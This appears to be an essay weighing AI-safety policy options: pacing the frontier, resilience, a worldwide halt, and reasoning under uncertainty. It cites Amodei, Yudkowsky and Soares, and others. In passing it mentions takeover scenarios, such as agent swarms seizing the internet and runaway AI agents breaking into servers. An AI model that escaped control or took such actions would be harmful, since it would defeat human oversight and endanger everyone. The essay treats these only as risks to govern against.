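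In September, Amodei (2026) went further still in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models because of the growing use of AI to build the next generation of AI and the attack on Hugging Face. In 2023 he had seen little point in a pause, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. It would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Now he thinks an extra year or two of research on current models could greatly reduce the risk.

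His plan has three steps. First, companies give outside evaluators permanent access, much like an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from their governments. Third, democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. According to *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express, he insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies.

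It is unclear whether this meets his own standard from January. The danger he describes, a swarm of agents that could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months, is specific and imminent, but it is still an extrapolation. He also wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index doesn't show this, but it can't include unreleased models, which a company can see in its own lab. The case for embedded evaluators hardly depends on any of this, since they would mainly check whether a company does what it claims. The case for limiting the pace does depend on it, and also requires that companies use the time well and that their rivals slow down too. A leading company might benefit from such a limit, which is another reason for outsiders to examine the evidence.

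People can also prepare to slow down AI development without deciding to do so. In July, Fortune (2026) reported on a statement in which staff from several rival AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools that pacing AI development would require. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Someone who sees only a small chance of needing those tools could reasonably support this request, because the tools would take time to build.

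Narayanan and Kapoor would rather invest in resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, because they think AI is hard to restrict. Controls on nuclear weapons have worked to some extent because the weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. They argue that AI has no equivalent and that competitors can match the best models within months. If restrictions gain only a few months, it is more useful to strengthen the likely targets of an attack. They suggest paying people to find security flaws in schools, hospitals and power grids, and screening orders for synthetic biology more carefully.

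Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about the harm done by unnecessary restrictions. In the 1990s the US government restricted the export of encryption software because it could help criminals. Courts and officials later rolled the rules back, and encryption became the basis of online banking. Resilience without such restrictions is enough only if defenders can keep up and people still control the steps between an AI system and serious harm. They expect both, because they think AI will spread slowly and won't greatly outperform people who use AI. If they are wrong, better-defended hospitals won't protect people from a system that can overpower the defenders. Resilience helps with smaller failures whoever is right, because a well-defended server is harder for both criminals and runaway AI agents to break into.

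### A worldwide halt

Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop the development of more capable AI everywhere. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they suggest that an international authority should monitor any collection of more than about eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024, and that countries should ban the publication of research on more powerful methods. As a last resort, they would accept military strikes on a data centre that broke the rules. Their case needs four claims:

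- Present methods could lead to superintelligence, perhaps soon.
- Whoever builds it will almost certainly lose control, however careful they are.
- Nobody can tell how close the threshold is, and studying weaker systems won't teach people enough to cross it safely.
- Enough countries would join a halt and enforce it.

A sudden jump in capabilities isn't on the list, because a threshold can lie on a smooth curve.

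Someone who thought the risk was only 10% might also want a halt, since that is a very high chance of everyone dying. But they would have to compare a halt with slowing down. Suppose, using invented figures, that the risk is 10% if companies slow down, 2% if a halt lasts, and 30% if a halt collapses because the least careful developers have carried on in secret. The halt is then better only if it has more than a 71% chance of lasting. Someone closer to Yudkowsky and Soares might put the risk at 90% if companies slow down, 2% if a halt lasts, and 95% if it collapses. For that person, a halt is better if it has more than about a 5% chance of lasting. So the case for a halt depends mostly on the claim that careful development would hardly help.

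Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects that claim. He calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build it first, the benefits are large, and he believes people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that people could not build it safely. He takes the harm of delay personally, since his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He proposes a law that includes limits on how fast AI can improve itself. As a small first experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable.

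In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) argues that Amodei's plan would slow AI development far too little. He had earlier compared the plan to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing to 50 when the driver needs to stop. He now thinks 85 would have been more accurate. Even if there were six more generations of Claude before the critical point, which he considers optimistic, the waiting periods would total only 84 days.

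He is right that 14 days is very little. But the comparison assumes an answer to the disputed question of how far ahead the driver can see. If the driver can see only a few centimetres ahead, 50 km/h is as deadly as 90, but with forty metres of visibility, a car can stop in time at 50 and not at 90. Amodei thinks experiments on current models let people see some way ahead, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares think those experiments give a misleading view.

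### Arguing from ignorance

Nobody knows how far ahead people can see, and some writers have tried to draw conclusions from that ignorance. The economist Tyler Cowen argued that no one can foresee the effects of a radically new technology, just as no one could when printing began, and that we should go ahead with it. Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* that Cowen started from having no idea how things will go and concluded that they will be fine.

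Alexander imagines that astronomers spot an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth. Nobody could predict what it would do, but that wouldn't make it safe. Listing a hundred possible outcomes and giving each a 1% chance wouldn't help, because they aren't equally likely. An estimate based on past frequencies would depend on what AI is compared to. No major invention has killed everyone, but by Alexander's count, more intelligent human species have replaced their predecessors about a dozen times. Preferring one comparison to the other requires an argument.

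The opposite mistake is to infer danger from ignorance. Alexander writes that if you are totally uncertain about a statement, you should give it a probability of 50%. (He doesn't use this rule for AI. His estimate at the time was 33%, which he said he reached by thinking about the question a lot.) Applied to "AI will kill everyone", the rule gives 50%. But it gives the same answer for "AI will enslave everyone" and "AI will make everyone better off", and these can't all have a 50% chance, because no two of them can be true together. Similarly, if nobody has proved that AI is safe, that is a reason to investigate, but it is very little evidence about the size of the risk.

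Under the precautionary principle, a more careful way of acting under uncertainty, decision-makers should roughly avoid policies that have a high enough chance of very serious harm, even if the benefits are great. Vredenburgh points out that what the principle recommends depends on what counts as one decision. Suppose the limit is a 1% chance of catastrophe and each new model adds 0.01%. Each release is well within the limit, and the principle may even favour it because of its benefits. But 200 releases have a combined risk of 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰, or about 2%, so the principle counts against the series. Given how politicians have handled climate change, Vredenburgh doubts that they will consider the combined long-term risk.

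Radiation safety rules deal with this problem by capping the total dose a hospital worker may receive in a year from many small exposures. To do the same for AI, regulators would have to estimate how much risk each model adds, and they have no equivalent of a radiation badge to measure it. The principle doesn't clearly favour a halt either, since enforcing one against a nuclear power could itself carry a significant chance of causing a catastrophe.

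Cappelen and colleagues thought a serious accident was more likely than careful reflection to bring about a ban. Vredenburgh replies that a regulator who kept safety rules weak in the hope of such an accident would be using its victims merely as a means of protecting others. Amodei's approach of collecting evidence through tests and disclosure avoids this objection if governments act on the evidence without waiting for an accident.
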